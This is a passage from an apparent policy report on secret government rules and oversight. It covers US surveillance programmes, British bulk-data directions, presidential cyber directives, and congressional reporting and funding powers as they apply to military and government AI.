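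The public still learned nothing from the revolt, which ended less of the surveillance than it seemed to. Goldsmith (2004) gave most of what remained a new legal basis in a 108-page opinion that May, arguing that Congress had authorised the surveillance when it authorised force against Al Qaeda. In July the NSA began moving its collection under secret orders from the surveillance court, starting with internet metadata, according to the classified version of the joint report, which the Offices of Inspectors General released in part in 2015.

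### What disclosure changed

The New York Times revealed the interception of calls and messages in December 2005, and Bush confirmed it within days. He did not confirm the metadata collection, which he had authorised in the same document. Gonzales, by then Attorney General, acknowledged in August 2007 that there had been "other" activities but gave no details. The inspectors general found that his Senate testimony had misled people who did not already know about the programme, but did not think he had intended to mislead them.

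The surveillance court took over the last part of the programme in January 2007. Congress passed a temporary law that August and a longer-lasting one, the FISA Amendments Act, in July 2008. The 2008 act gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he had acknowledged. It also ordered the inspectors general to investigate, which is why so many of these dates and numbers are available.

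The surveillance power grew after it was disclosed, although people who favour publicity sometimes assume that disclosure will shrink a secret power. But Congress had now voted for it, and its text was public. The NSA's lawyers had raised the possibility of amending FISA in September 2001. The agency's inspector general found no reply from the White House, but did find some anecdotal evidence that officials feared a public debate would expose their methods. The 2008 debate does not entirely disprove that fear, since the press had already exposed the main method. But the benefits of avoiding the debate look modest. The programme gave the FBI some value in particular cases but generally played a limited role in the bureau's counterterrorism work, and the CIA never set up a way to measure the programme's usefulness.

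Judges dismissed most challenges on grounds such as state secrets or lack of standing, so courts did little to settle whether the original programme was lawful. *Clapper v. Amnesty*, which challenged the 2008 law, failed on standing.

### The secret meaning of Section 215

The bulk collection of phone records stayed secret for much longer. In 2006 the government moved it from the President's authority to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a public law that lets the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that nearly all the call records of certain phone companies were relevant, according to the oversight board's description in Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations*.

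The reasoning was that analysts could not know in advance which records they would need. They would start with a *seed*, usually a suspected terrorist's phone number, look up every number it had contacted, and then do the same for those numbers, up to three steps out. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single seed would lead to about a million phones. A reader of Section 215 would have taken the word "relevant" as a limit.

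More members of Congress could learn about this than about Bush's order, and some objected. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, told the Senate in May 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Senator Mark Udall gave similar warnings. But neither could say publicly what the interpretation was, so voters who heard them had no specific rule to object to. Congress extended Section 215 that month.

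Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders to the press, which published it in June 2013. Thirteen senators then asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, for an unclassified report. They wanted the public and Congress to have a "long overdue debate", as Free Government Information quotes them. The board lost its quorum in January 2025.

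In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and only one in which they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect. Its members also concluded, by three votes to two, that the programme was unlawful. Section 215's relevance requirement would exclude nothing if every call record counted as relevant. A separate statute also forbids phone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and Section 215 orders are not on the list, as the Board recalled in a later report.

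The government also argued that Congress had adopted the secret interpretation of Section 215 as its own, because it renewed the section after officials offered members a classified explanation of the programme. This argument bears directly on whether briefings amount to oversight. The Board rejected it, in a passage that Techdirt (2014) reprints, because accepting it would undermine the public's ability to "know what the law is" and to hold representatives accountable for it. The Board seems right. Courts normally presume that when Congress renews a law, it knows how judges have read it, but that presumption makes sense because anyone can look up the judges' reading, including voters who object to it.

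Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government would need a court order based on a specific search term. The Act also requires the Director of National Intelligence to review every surveillance court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and to publish as much of it as practicable. If the director must withhold a whole opinion to protect national security, the public should at least get an unclassified summary.

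Since then the government has published redacted opinions that it would almost certainly have kept secret ten years earlier. It released one from April 2017, on improper NSA searches for Americans' communications, within about two weeks. In another, from October 2018, a judge found that the FBI's rules for similar searches violated both the statute and the Constitution. The government published that one almost a year later, after its appeal had ended. The Act made publishing such opinions a duty, but it is hard to say how much of this disclosure is due to the Act, because officials had already started publishing them voluntarily after Snowden's leak.

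But that duty covers only the surveillance court. It would not cover Bush's October 2001 order or Yoo's opinion, nor would it cover a classified annex on AI or a Commerce Department lawyer's view of what counts as an export.

### Britain's secret directions

British ministers used a public law even vaguer than Section 215. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give a communications company directions in the interests of national security. The minister had to show Parliament each direction unless disclosure would harm national security or someone's commercial interests, and the company had to keep it secret if told to. Ministers used this power to obtain bulk communications data, much the same as the American metadata, for GCHQ (the British equivalent of the NSA) from 2001 and for MI5 (the domestic security service) from 2005.

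The campaign group Privacy International was already suing the agencies over other bulk datasets when it added a claim about section 94 in September 2015 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2016, *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*). That November, the government admitted the practice when it published a draft law to replace section 94.

The case went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. In *Privacy International v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), the tribunal held that section 94 allowed the directions under domestic law. It also held that the practice had breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights until the government admitted to it, largely because people could not have foreseen it from the published law and there was too little supervision.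 In effect, the tribunal treated the secrecy of a rule as part of what made it unlawful, which no American court had done with Bush's order.

More faults emerged once outsiders could examine the directions. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2018) found that for over a decade many of them had left GCHQ to choose what data to demand, although the law gave that choice to the minister. In *Privacy International v SSFCA & Ors* (2021), the tribunal found that the scheme was also incompatible with European Union law.

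The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 now requires a minister who wants bulk communications data to issue a warrant, which a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve. A commissioner must also approve ministers' notices requiring companies to take steps for national security or to maintain the technical means of complying with warrants. The commissioners work with an inspectorate, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), and publish how often they refuse approval.

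| Type of application, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk communications data | 24 | 0 |
| Bulk interception | 27 | 0 |
| Bulk hacking of equipment | 29 | 0 |
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 1 |
| Targeted hacking of equipment | 3,036 | 8 |

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 13 refusals across all powers. The other four concerned a bulk dataset and legally privileged material. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* attributes the previous year's similarly low numbers to careful applications and rigorous judges, but deferential judges would produce the same numbers. The commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases in 2024, and applicants revised some of those requests, so the number of refusals understates the commissioners' influence, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

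IPCO's inspections are easier to assess. In 2024 it considered a dispute over a public code of practice on communications data. MI5 and GCHQ had argued that when a company voluntarily handed over data, its customers had enough notice because statutes set out the agencies' powers. The Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, called it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to know such complex legislation, and ruled that the agencies had made an error. The government later removed the disputed paragraph from the code. The agencies largely got what they wanted, as the American ones had in 2008, but anyone can read the old rule, the objection and the new rule.

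Leveson can also demand documents. When the Foreign Secretary refused to show him some assessments in July 2024, he made a formal request under his legal powers, and a new Foreign Secretary handed them over that September. When Conyers asked the National Security Council for an index of directives in 1991, he did not get one.

Parts of the British system remain secret. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that any national security notices exist. The public knows of Apple's challenge to the government's power to issue technical notices because the tribunal ordered disclosure of the "bare facts" in April 2025. Judges also depend on what the agencies tell them. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026), which the Commissioner published in July, examines how MI5 came to give false evidence to that court and to the tribunal.

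### Delay, and the comparison with AI

| Secret authority | In use from | Public from | Delay | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's order, interception of content | October 2001 | December 2005 | 4 years | Press report based on leaks |
| Court's interpretation of Section 215 | 2006 | June 2013 | 7 years | Snowden's leak |
| Section 94 directions for bulk data | 2001 | November 2015 | 14 years | Government admission, during a lawsuit and before a new law |

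The Section 215 figure understates how long the collection stayed secret, because the NSA had been collecting phone records since October 2001, nearly 12 years before the leak. These are also only the cases that became public. No briefed legislator or judge made the rule public in any of them, though a parliamentary committee helped reveal the existence of some of Britain's other bulk datasets in March 2015. Briefings informed a few people but did not give them the advice or the freedom to speak that they needed to act on what they learned.

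The closest parallel with AI is the secret interpretation of public law, like the one behind the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. FISA had explicitly banned unauthorised surveillance since 1978, but the NSA carried it out, relying on a legal opinion that almost nobody could read. Officials could use a similar opinion to get around NSPM-11's ban on unlawful AI surveillance.

The comparison is weaker for private companies. The NSA also relied on them in 2001, when three firms gave it access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the country. But the firms mainly supplied the connection and the data, while the NSA chose the targets and analysed the results. An AI developer trains the model, decides what it will refuse to do and often runs it on its own computers. Some of the working rules may therefore be in a contract or in the model itself, and a law on publishing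 court opinions would not cover them. IPCO now checks how public authorities use AI alongside their surveillance powers, including AI features in ordinary commercial software, but it does not inspect the developers.

Private control can also shorten the delay before disclosure. The phone companies kept quiet for years, through 147 letters asking for their help, while Anthropic announced its export letter on the day it arrived. But private control helps only when a secret rule hurts the company's business. A developer that profits from a classified contract has as much reason to stay silent as the phone companies did.

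Companies could also say no. The NSA told them that taking part was voluntary, and one internet provider stayed out because it feared being sued. In 2003, another company asked for a written legal opinion from the Attorney General and received a letter directing it to comply. Under NSPM-11, agencies must make sure that a developer cannot switch off a system they depend on. A developer with doubts about a secret rule would therefore have to raise them before signing the contract, when it might not yet know that the rule existed.

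## Cyber directives: how Congress and the public sought the text

Nobody outside the government could ask for Bush's surveillance order while its existence was secret. Three directives on cybersecurity and hacking were easier to seek, because the press or the White House revealed each one's existence within about three months. Journalists, campaigners and members of Congress tried to get the text, with very different results.

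| | NSPD-54 | PPD-20 | NSPM-13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | George W. Bush | Obama | Trump |
| Issued | 8 January 2008 | October 2012 | August or September 2018 |
| First public knowledge | January 2008, press report | 2012, press report | August and September 2018, press reports and a White House statement |
| Access for Congress | Closed hearing, March 2008 | Some committee leaders reportedly saw the rules | Committee members read it by March 2020 |
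| Public text | June 2014, with redactions | June 2013 | None |
| Means of disclosure | Freedom of information lawsuit | Leak | Not disclosed |

### NSPD-54 and a five-year request

NSPD-54 set up the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative to protect government networks from intruders. The Washington Post revealed the directive within weeks. A passage quoted in Schneier's *NSA Monitoring U.S. Government Internet Traffic* describes an order letting the NSA and other intelligence agencies monitor the networks of every federal agency.

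Officials from four agencies testified to a Senate committee behind closed doors that March. According to FAS's *New Details on the National Cyber Security Initiative*, the committee's leaders, Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins, later obtained a few unclassified details, including how officials planned to protect privacy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee complained in *Report 110-335 on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2009* that "virtually everything about the initiative is highly classified", which ruled out public debate about privacy. The committee also thought secrecy would defeat the administration's plan to deter cyberattacks. It contrasted this with the Cold War, when neither superpower disclosed its weapon designs but each knew what the other's weapons could do and when it might use them.

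The committee also concluded that some projects mainly supported foreign intelligence collection, so the government's networks would get less protection than one would expect from the planned $17 billion. Voters could read this in the report, but the committee put further information in its own classified annex.

On 2 March 2010, the Obama White House published a summary of the initiative's 12 parts. Aftergood (2010), in *White House Offers Glimpse of Cybersecurity Program*, pointed out that the summary didn't cover offensive operations and that the directive itself was still secret. He doubted that people could have much of a discussion without knowing the legal authorities involved.

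The civil liberties group EPIC requested the directive from the NSA in June 2009 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The NSA found a copy and referred the request to the National Security Council, which EPIC says never replied. The group sued in February 2010. The NSA argued that it could withhold the whole directive as a confidential presidential communication, and cited classification as an additional ground for only one paragraph.

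In October 2013, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the NSA in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* on a point that neither side had argued. She explained that FOIA covers only *agency records*, which an agency must have created or obtained and also control. The NSA had obtained the directive, but Howell held that the White House controlled it because the White House's accompanying memo barred recipients from distributing it without permission, limited copies within each agency to people with a need to know, and redirected public requests to the White House.

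On this reasoning, a President can put a directive beyond the reach of FOIA by attaching strict handling instructions, without having to show that its release would harm anyone. Howell called EPIC's warning about secret law "appealing" but considered herself bound by a recent appeals court decision on White House visitor logs. She also found two earlier cases in which requesters had sought such directives, or information about them, and lost. In one, from 1978, the government had withheld even a list of titles and numbers from the Nixon years, much like the index that Conyers requested in 1991.

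EPIC appealed. On 5 June 2014, before the government had filed its brief, the NSA released the directive with light redactions. EPIC and NSA's *Joint Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Appeal as Moot* then asked the appeals court to dismiss the case and cancel Howell's ruling on the directive. The release had made the appeal moot, so the court cancelled the ruling that July without deciding whether a directive is an agency record. EPIC (2014) announced that the court had ruled in its favour, but another judge could still follow Howell's reasoning.

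Aftergood (2014) wrote in *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy* that most of the text had always been unclassified. Readers can check this in the White House's *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (2008), where nearly every paragraph has its own classification marking. Paragraph 49, marked unclassified and for official use only, gave five officials 120 days to write a plan for using "offensive capabilities to defend U.S. information systems", yet the 2010 summary left it out. Someone who read only the summary could have thought the initiative was purely defensive.

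EPIC lists other differences between the summary and the text, some of them less important. For example, it highlights an order to increase "predictive, behavioral" analysis, but the directive says the analysis is meant to anticipate *foreign* cyber and technology developments.

### PPD-20 and the President's approval

President Obama's PPD-20 set the rules for hacking operations. After the Washington Post reported its existence in 2012, EPIC requested the directive and the NSA refused to release it. The White House then released a summary. EPIC's *White House Releases Unclassified Summary of Presidential Cybersecurity Directive* (2013) quotes the summary's statement that the directive "established principles and processes" for cyber operations. Readers could learn from this that an approval process existed, but not who had to approve what.

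The Guardian published the leaked directive in June 2013, in a story reprinted by Common Dreams (2013). The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-20* defines an offensive operation broadly as one meant to disrupt, manipulate or destroy computers outside the government's own networks, or things those computers control, for reasons other than defence or gathering intelligence. Suppose the military wanted to shut down a hostile group's server in another country. Officials had to work through these rules:

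- The head of the department running the operation judged whether it was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These were loss of life, significant retaliation or property damage, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy. If so, the President had to approve it.
- The President also had to approve any offensive operation likely to have effects inside the United States.
- The country where the effects would occur had to consent, unless the operation was part of a military action the President had approved or the President made an exception.
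- Officials had to coordinate with other agencies and consider matters such as the loss of intelligence, the stability of the internet and the effect on Americans.

The text of PPD-20 doesn't quite require the President's approval for every offensive operation abroad, although news reports often said it did. Its consent rule has nearly the same effect, since a hostile government is very unlikely to agree to an attack on its own computers.

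The text also let the department that wanted to run an operation decide for itself whether the consequences would be significant enough to involve the President, a weakness nobody could have found in the summary. In an emergency, department heads could also take defensive action without prior approval if it was meant to be nonlethal and unlikely to have significant consequences. They had to tell the President as soon as feasible and report on their operations every year, but PPD-20 did not require them to report to Congress.

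### NSPM-13 and the committees

Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018. CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* reported that an administration official wouldn't say what had replaced it. A month later John Bolton, the national security advisor, announced that Trump had authorised offensive operations and that the new directive "effectively reverses those restraints". He wanted foreign governments to know this so that they would expect retaliation. The Senate committee had made a similar argument about deterrence ten years earlier, but Bolton did not disclose the directive's rules.

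The public knows very little about those rules. The Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, gave the main official description in a March 2020 speech, published in a law journal as *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). He said NSPM-13 allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the Defense Secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace". Another official said the directive gave more authority to the people who needed to make decisions (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded 'operational success,' Federal CISO says*).

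Neither description specifies which targets or effects the Secretary may approve, or when commanders may act on their own. Before the 2018 midterm elections, for instance, Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, temporarily shut down the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. Under PPD-20, an offensive operation like this would have needed the President's approval because Russia would not have consented, but outsiders cannot tell what NSPM-13 requires.

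In February 2019, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and of its subcommittee on emerging threats asked Trump for a copy of his cyberwarfare directive. They still had not received it in July, when the House voted to demand every presidential memorandum on the Defense Department's cyber operations. Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat who supported giving Cyber Command more freedom, told reporters he couldn't recall the government withholding a document of this significance from Congress (Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019)).

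Senators were less concerned. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, was "very comfortable" with his briefings and saw no need for the documents. But briefers choose what to include, as members learned from the surveillance programme. Mac Thornberry, the senior Republican on the House committee, said Obama's officials had shared their rules for certain cyber operations, and that the White House counsel had now agreed to follow that precedent.

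The committee still had to wait eight months. In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress gave the White House 30 days to provide the documents, according to C4ISRNET's *After tug of war, White House shows cyber memo to Congress* (2020). Trump signed the act on 20 December 2019, so the documents were due in mid-January. House members first read NSPM-13 in the second week of March, about seven weeks after the deadline. Members of the Senate committee could also review it (MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*).

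Langevin said afterwards that he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". He did not say what the checks were, so voters have to take his word for it. His opinion is somewhat more credible because he had spent a year criticising the White House. But a member who concluded the opposite could not have told voters which check was missing.

The journalist Patrick Howell O'Neill requested the text from the Defense Department in January 2020 and received interim replies (O'Neill (2020), in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 13*). No public copy was on record in early December 2026. The Hudson Institute's *NSPM-13 and the Future of Cyber Warfare* (2022) advertised a discussion of the directive's future. Without the text or a later version, however, outsiders cannot check how far presidents have since widened or narrowed the delegation.

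### What the military must report

Congress had begun writing reporting rules before Trump issued NSPM-13. The defence act for fiscal 2018 required quarterly briefings on cyber operations and notice when the military uses cyber weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). The main provisions are now in sections 394 to 396 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces.

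| Provision | What the Defense Secretary must provide | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 394 | Briefing on military cyber operations | Every quarter |
| Section 395 | Written notice of each sensitive military cyber operation | Within 48 hours after it |
| Section 395 | Notice of changes to the reporting procedures | At least 14 days before the change |
| Section 396 | Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter |
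| Section 396 | Written notice that the military has used a cyber weapon | Within 48 hours after use |
| Defence act for fiscal 2020 | Summary of all named cyber operations in the previous calendar year | 1 March |

These reports go to the congressional defense committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses, and none go to the public. The legal reviews in section 396 assess whether a weapon complies with international law, but because the results are combined, a committee may not learn which weapon concerned a lawyer.

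The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* exempts covert actions, which have their own reporting system, and training exercises to which every affected country has consented. If news of an operation leaks, the Secretary must notify the committees. Since 2019, the Secretary or a designee has also had to sign the written notice that follows a verbal one. Congress rewrote the definition of a sensitive operation in the act for fiscal 2021. Whether an operation counts as sensitive depends partly on the department's own estimates of its risks, such as retaliation, a weakness that PPD-20 shared.

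These laws mostly require that Congress be notified of operations, which reveals the rules only indirectly. A committee could receive every notice on time without knowing what the President had authorised the Secretary to do. If it learned that the military had disabled a foreign power station, it could ask whether the attack was wise, but not whether it exceeded that authority. The access provision in the fiscal 2020 act was meant to address this. The House version covered only memoranda on the department's operations in cyberspace, so similar wording would not cover an AI annex on other subjects.

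### What disclosure changed, and what harm it did

None of these disclosures is known to have changed a directive. NSPD-54 was released more than six years after Bush signed it and five years after he left office. The release corrected the public record on offensive planning, but too late for the 2008 debates over whether to fund the initiative.

The PPD-20 leak was more useful because the directive was still in force, so when Trump rescinded it five years later, people knew what he was removing. Jason Healey, a former White House official, could list specific dangers of looser controls, such as hitting the wrong target or unknowingly launching an attack during a diplomatic negotiation. Rounds could reply that the old process was "ineffective" and "bureaucratic", but outsiders could not compare it with the new one.

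There is little public evidence of the harms officials predicted. In the NSPD-54 case, the government argued that release would limit the President's ability to communicate decisions privately. No public document records such an effect, and the NSA released the text without a court order.

PPD-20 is a better test because it stayed in force for five years after a leak made its text public. The critics who wanted to replace it complained about slow approvals, not about the leak. This suggests that a government can operate under an approval rule that the public can read, at least for a while.

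But the leak may have done harm that outsiders cannot see. A foreign government that knew about the consent rule could have routed its attacks through a neutral country, hoping the Americans would hesitate to respond there. Rounds complained that hostile states used third-party computers in this way, although attackers had good reasons to do so whether or not they had read PPD-20. The government would probably classify any damage assessment, so the lack of a public one isn't strong evidence that the leak did no harm.

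There is no public record of NSPM-13's text leaking since committee members read it in 2020. This is a point in favour of showing such documents to Congress, but it is not evidence about the effects of publishing them.

### What carries over to AI

Delegation is the closest parallel between cyber and AI policy. Ney argued that the Defense Department must develop, review and approve cyber operations at "warp-speed". Military users of AI have the same reason to move decisions down the chain of command. Control then depends more on the limits that a President or Defense Secretary sets in advance, and those limits are the secret part of NSPM-13.

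Notifying Congress afterward also becomes less useful as operations speed up. If AI agents broke into 500 foreign computers a day and the military took the full 48 hours to report, it could make about 1,000 intrusions before the committees heard of the first. The department might also treat all of them as one operation and send a single notice at the end. Section 395 applies whatever tools the military uses, so using AI should not remove the duty to report, but Congress might need to define where one operation ends and the next begins.

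Reviews under section 396 have a similar problem, because a developer can update an AI model after lawyers have reviewed it, and the new version may behave differently. The section covers a capability "intended for use as a weapon", so officials could argue that a general model that finds software flaws falls outside it until somebody uses the model in an attack.

PPD-20's main rule would work well for AI. A President could list the consequences, such as loss of life, that no commander may risk without higher approval, and apply the list to AI systems as well as hacking tools. The list could be public, as PPD-20's has been since the leak.

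The argument for keeping cyber directives secret applies less well to AI directives. Offensive hacking often depends on access to a particular network, which the target can close once it finds out. PPD-20 warns that gaining access and building the tools may take considerable time. A requirement to test an AI system, or to have an officer confirm a target, doesn't depend on such access, so publishing it would usually harm the military less.

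The cyber reporting laws apply to AI only when it is used for hacking. If the military used AI to disable a radar station's computers, and the operation counted as sensitive, section 395 would require notice to the committees within 48 hours. It would not require notice if the same AI recommended the station as a missile target.

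## What Congress and official watchdogs can see and change

The cyber reporting laws are a small part of what Congress can do about secret rules. Members can learn what the executive branch is doing, question officials about it in public, forbid it, or refuse to fund it. A member with one of these powers often lacks the others. In 2003 Senator Rockefeller knew about the NSA's surveillance programme but could not question anyone about it in public. In 1991 Conyers could hold hearings on Bush's directives but didn't know what was in them.

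### The right to be told

Intelligence agencies have the broadest duty to report. By statute, they must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they are planning. Since 2010, they have also had to explain the legal basis for an activity if either committee asks. This comes close to a right to see secret interpretations of public laws, but a committee has to know enough to ask, and an agency may offer a summary instead of the legal opinion.

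Stricter rules apply to covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad without the United States acknowledging its part. The President normally gives both intelligence committees a signed finding before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances" the President may tell only the Gang of Eight, but must then give reasons in writing and reconsider the restriction within 180 days.

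The legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, so the armed services and appropriations committees oversee most military uses of AI, rather than the intelligence committees. The Defense Secretary must notify them in writing within 48 hours of a *sensitive military operation*, which mostly means killing or capturing someone outside a declared war zone. The law does not require the notice to say whether AI helped choose the target.

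A provision in the defence act for fiscal 2018 comes closer to covering rules. It requires the President to notify several committees within 30 days of any change to the legal or policy framework for using military force. That would probably include a rule on what evidence an officer needs before striking a person identified by an AI system, but probably not a rule on how to test the system.

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do. The intelligence committees employ specialists with clearances. Other members may have one suitably cleared aide or none, and may have to interpret a technical document alone in a secure room. Most of them would struggle to understand an annex on AI testing.

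Committee boundaries also make oversight harder. Trump divided the work under EO 14409 among the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, so the committees on banking, armed services, intelligence and homeland security could each claim part of it, but none would automatically see all of it.

The president can also claim executive privilege over presidential documents. Congress and the executive branch usually bargain over such claims and rarely let a court decide. They bargained over NSPM-13 too, and the White House gave ground only after Congress had set a deadline in law.

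### Hearings, subpoenas and disclosure

A committee that wants more information can call officials to a public hearing and subpoena them if they refuse. The majority party generally controls both hearings and subpoenas, and Democrats take over Congress in January 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more of both then, starting with sales of Nvidia's chips.

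Subpoenas are weaker against the executive branch than against a company. If an official defies one, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to do so when the President has claimed privilege. The main alternative is a lawsuit, which can be slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

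Congress can also make classified information public itself. Under rules both chambers adopted in the 1970s, an intelligence committee may vote to disclose it in the public interest. The President then has five days to object. If he does, the committee can refer the matter to its full chamber, which makes the final decision.

The House Intelligence Committee used its version in February 2018 to release a memo by its Republican majority on surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump did not object to that release, but he did object when the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, which came out later with redactions. Neither chamber is known to have published a secret over a President's continuing objection.

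Individual members can get around this procedure because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Wyden could have described the secret interpretation of Section 215 on the Senate floor in 2011 without going to prison. But his colleagues could have expelled him or taken away his committee seat, and he would probably have learned no more secrets. These risks give the members who know the most about a rule the strongest reasons to keep quiet about it.

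### Forbidding and funding

Congress can forbid something only by statute. A President who issued a secret rule is unlikely to sign a law against it, so members usually attach limits to bills that he can't easily veto, such as the annual defence authorisation act and spending bills.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The bill could bar the use of that money to operate a particular kind of AI system, with wording such as "none of these funds may be used". But the committee's text, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still an internal draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was supposed to fund.

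In 2003, Congress used this power to cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department project to search large collections of personal data for signs of terrorist plots. The same act let some of the project's software tools continue for foreign intelligence, but described them in a classified annex, so a voter who read the act could learn that there was an exception but not what it covered. Reporters later traced several of the tools to an NSA research office.

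Classified annexes are routine. The yearly intelligence act has one that sets how much each agency may spend, and members of Congress can read it in a secure room. Congress therefore publishes some of its limits on the executive branch and keeps others secret, for many of the same reasons that presidents give for keeping their directives secret.

Congress can also use its control of money on a smaller scale, to make officials hand over information. The defence act for fiscal 2026 held back a quarter of the Defense Secretary's travel budget until he gave the committees unedited video of strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds similar limits in the Senate's next defence bill, which restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. The penalty is mild, but a committee can impose it without shutting down a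 programme it may support.

EO 14409 largely avoids Congress's funding power because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, it relies on money that Congress has already provided. The Treasury, for instance, did not specifically ask for funds in 2027 for the clearinghouse on AI-related vulnerabilities Trump ordered it to set up. Members normally question an agency about a new programme when it asks them to pay for it, so they lost that opportunity here.

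### Three documents and who may demand them

These rights apply very differently to the secret annex to NSPM-11, the classified benchmark under EO 14409, and a waiver of the Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09).

| Document | Committees with a specific legal right | What they must receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 annex | None to the text; intelligence committees for any intelligence activity it sets in motion | An account of the activity and, on request, its legal basis | No fixed date |
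| EO 14409 benchmark | None | Nothing automatically | None |
| Waiver of Directive 3000.09 | Armed services and appropriations committees of both houses | Reasons, description of the weapon or technology, expected duration | 30 days after the waiver |

Congress enacted the waiver rule. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the text and marks it as law. Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. If the department waived the directive for an armed drone on 1 December 2026, it would have until 31 December to tell the committees, and a short campaign with the drone could be over by then.

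The main notice must be unclassified, although the Secretary can put details in a classified annex. Nobody has to publish the notice, but a member who reads the unclassified part can discuss it more freely than Rockefeller could discuss his briefings.

This provision applies to the directive and "any successor directive", so the department cannot avoid it by changing the title. But officials need a waiver only to skip something the directive requires. If the update that Trump ordered in June removed the senior-level review of some weapons, officials could field those weapons without a waiver, so the committees would receive no notice.

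An older law partly fills the gap. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires that the same committees be briefed on any change to the directive, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. If the department updated the directive by its 3 September deadline, the briefing was due by 3 October. The committees may therefore know whether the update exists, even though no public record of it has turned up.

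The annex is harder for Congress to oversee. If it changed the rules on when the military may use force, the fiscal 2018 law should require notice to Congress within 30 days. But the President's lawyers would decide whether it had changed those rules, and members who haven't read the annex could hardly dispute their decision.

A committee can only ask for the benchmark. An official might reply that testing a company's model is not an intelligence activity, so the duty to keep the intelligence committees informed does not apply. The most practical solution seems to be for the armed services committees, which also oversee the NSA, to add a reporting requirement to the next defence act.

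### What the defence acts say about AI

The waiver rule is one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026. Many are meant to speed up adoption, according to Basumallik and her colleagues' review for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* notes that the act also covers how the intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

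The most ambitious provision created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Defense Department officials. The committee must write a policy on advanced AI, including AI that approaches human-level general ability, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. As of 30 June, three months after the deadline to set it up, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed, but the department doesn't have to tell anyone when it sets the committee up. The committee has no budget or staff and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the department for a briefing on its plans, and the LawAI review suggests that sustained interest from even one member of Congress could keep the committee going.

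Another provision requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the department uses. A team has until June 2027 to design it, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The defence committees get a briefing within 30 days of each main milestone, which should let them ask about problems before the work is finished. But Congress set no minimum level of performance, and a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. The department would therefore have to assess a model that 5,000 clerks use to write emails but not one that 40 analysts use to pick targets, even though the targeting model could matter far more.

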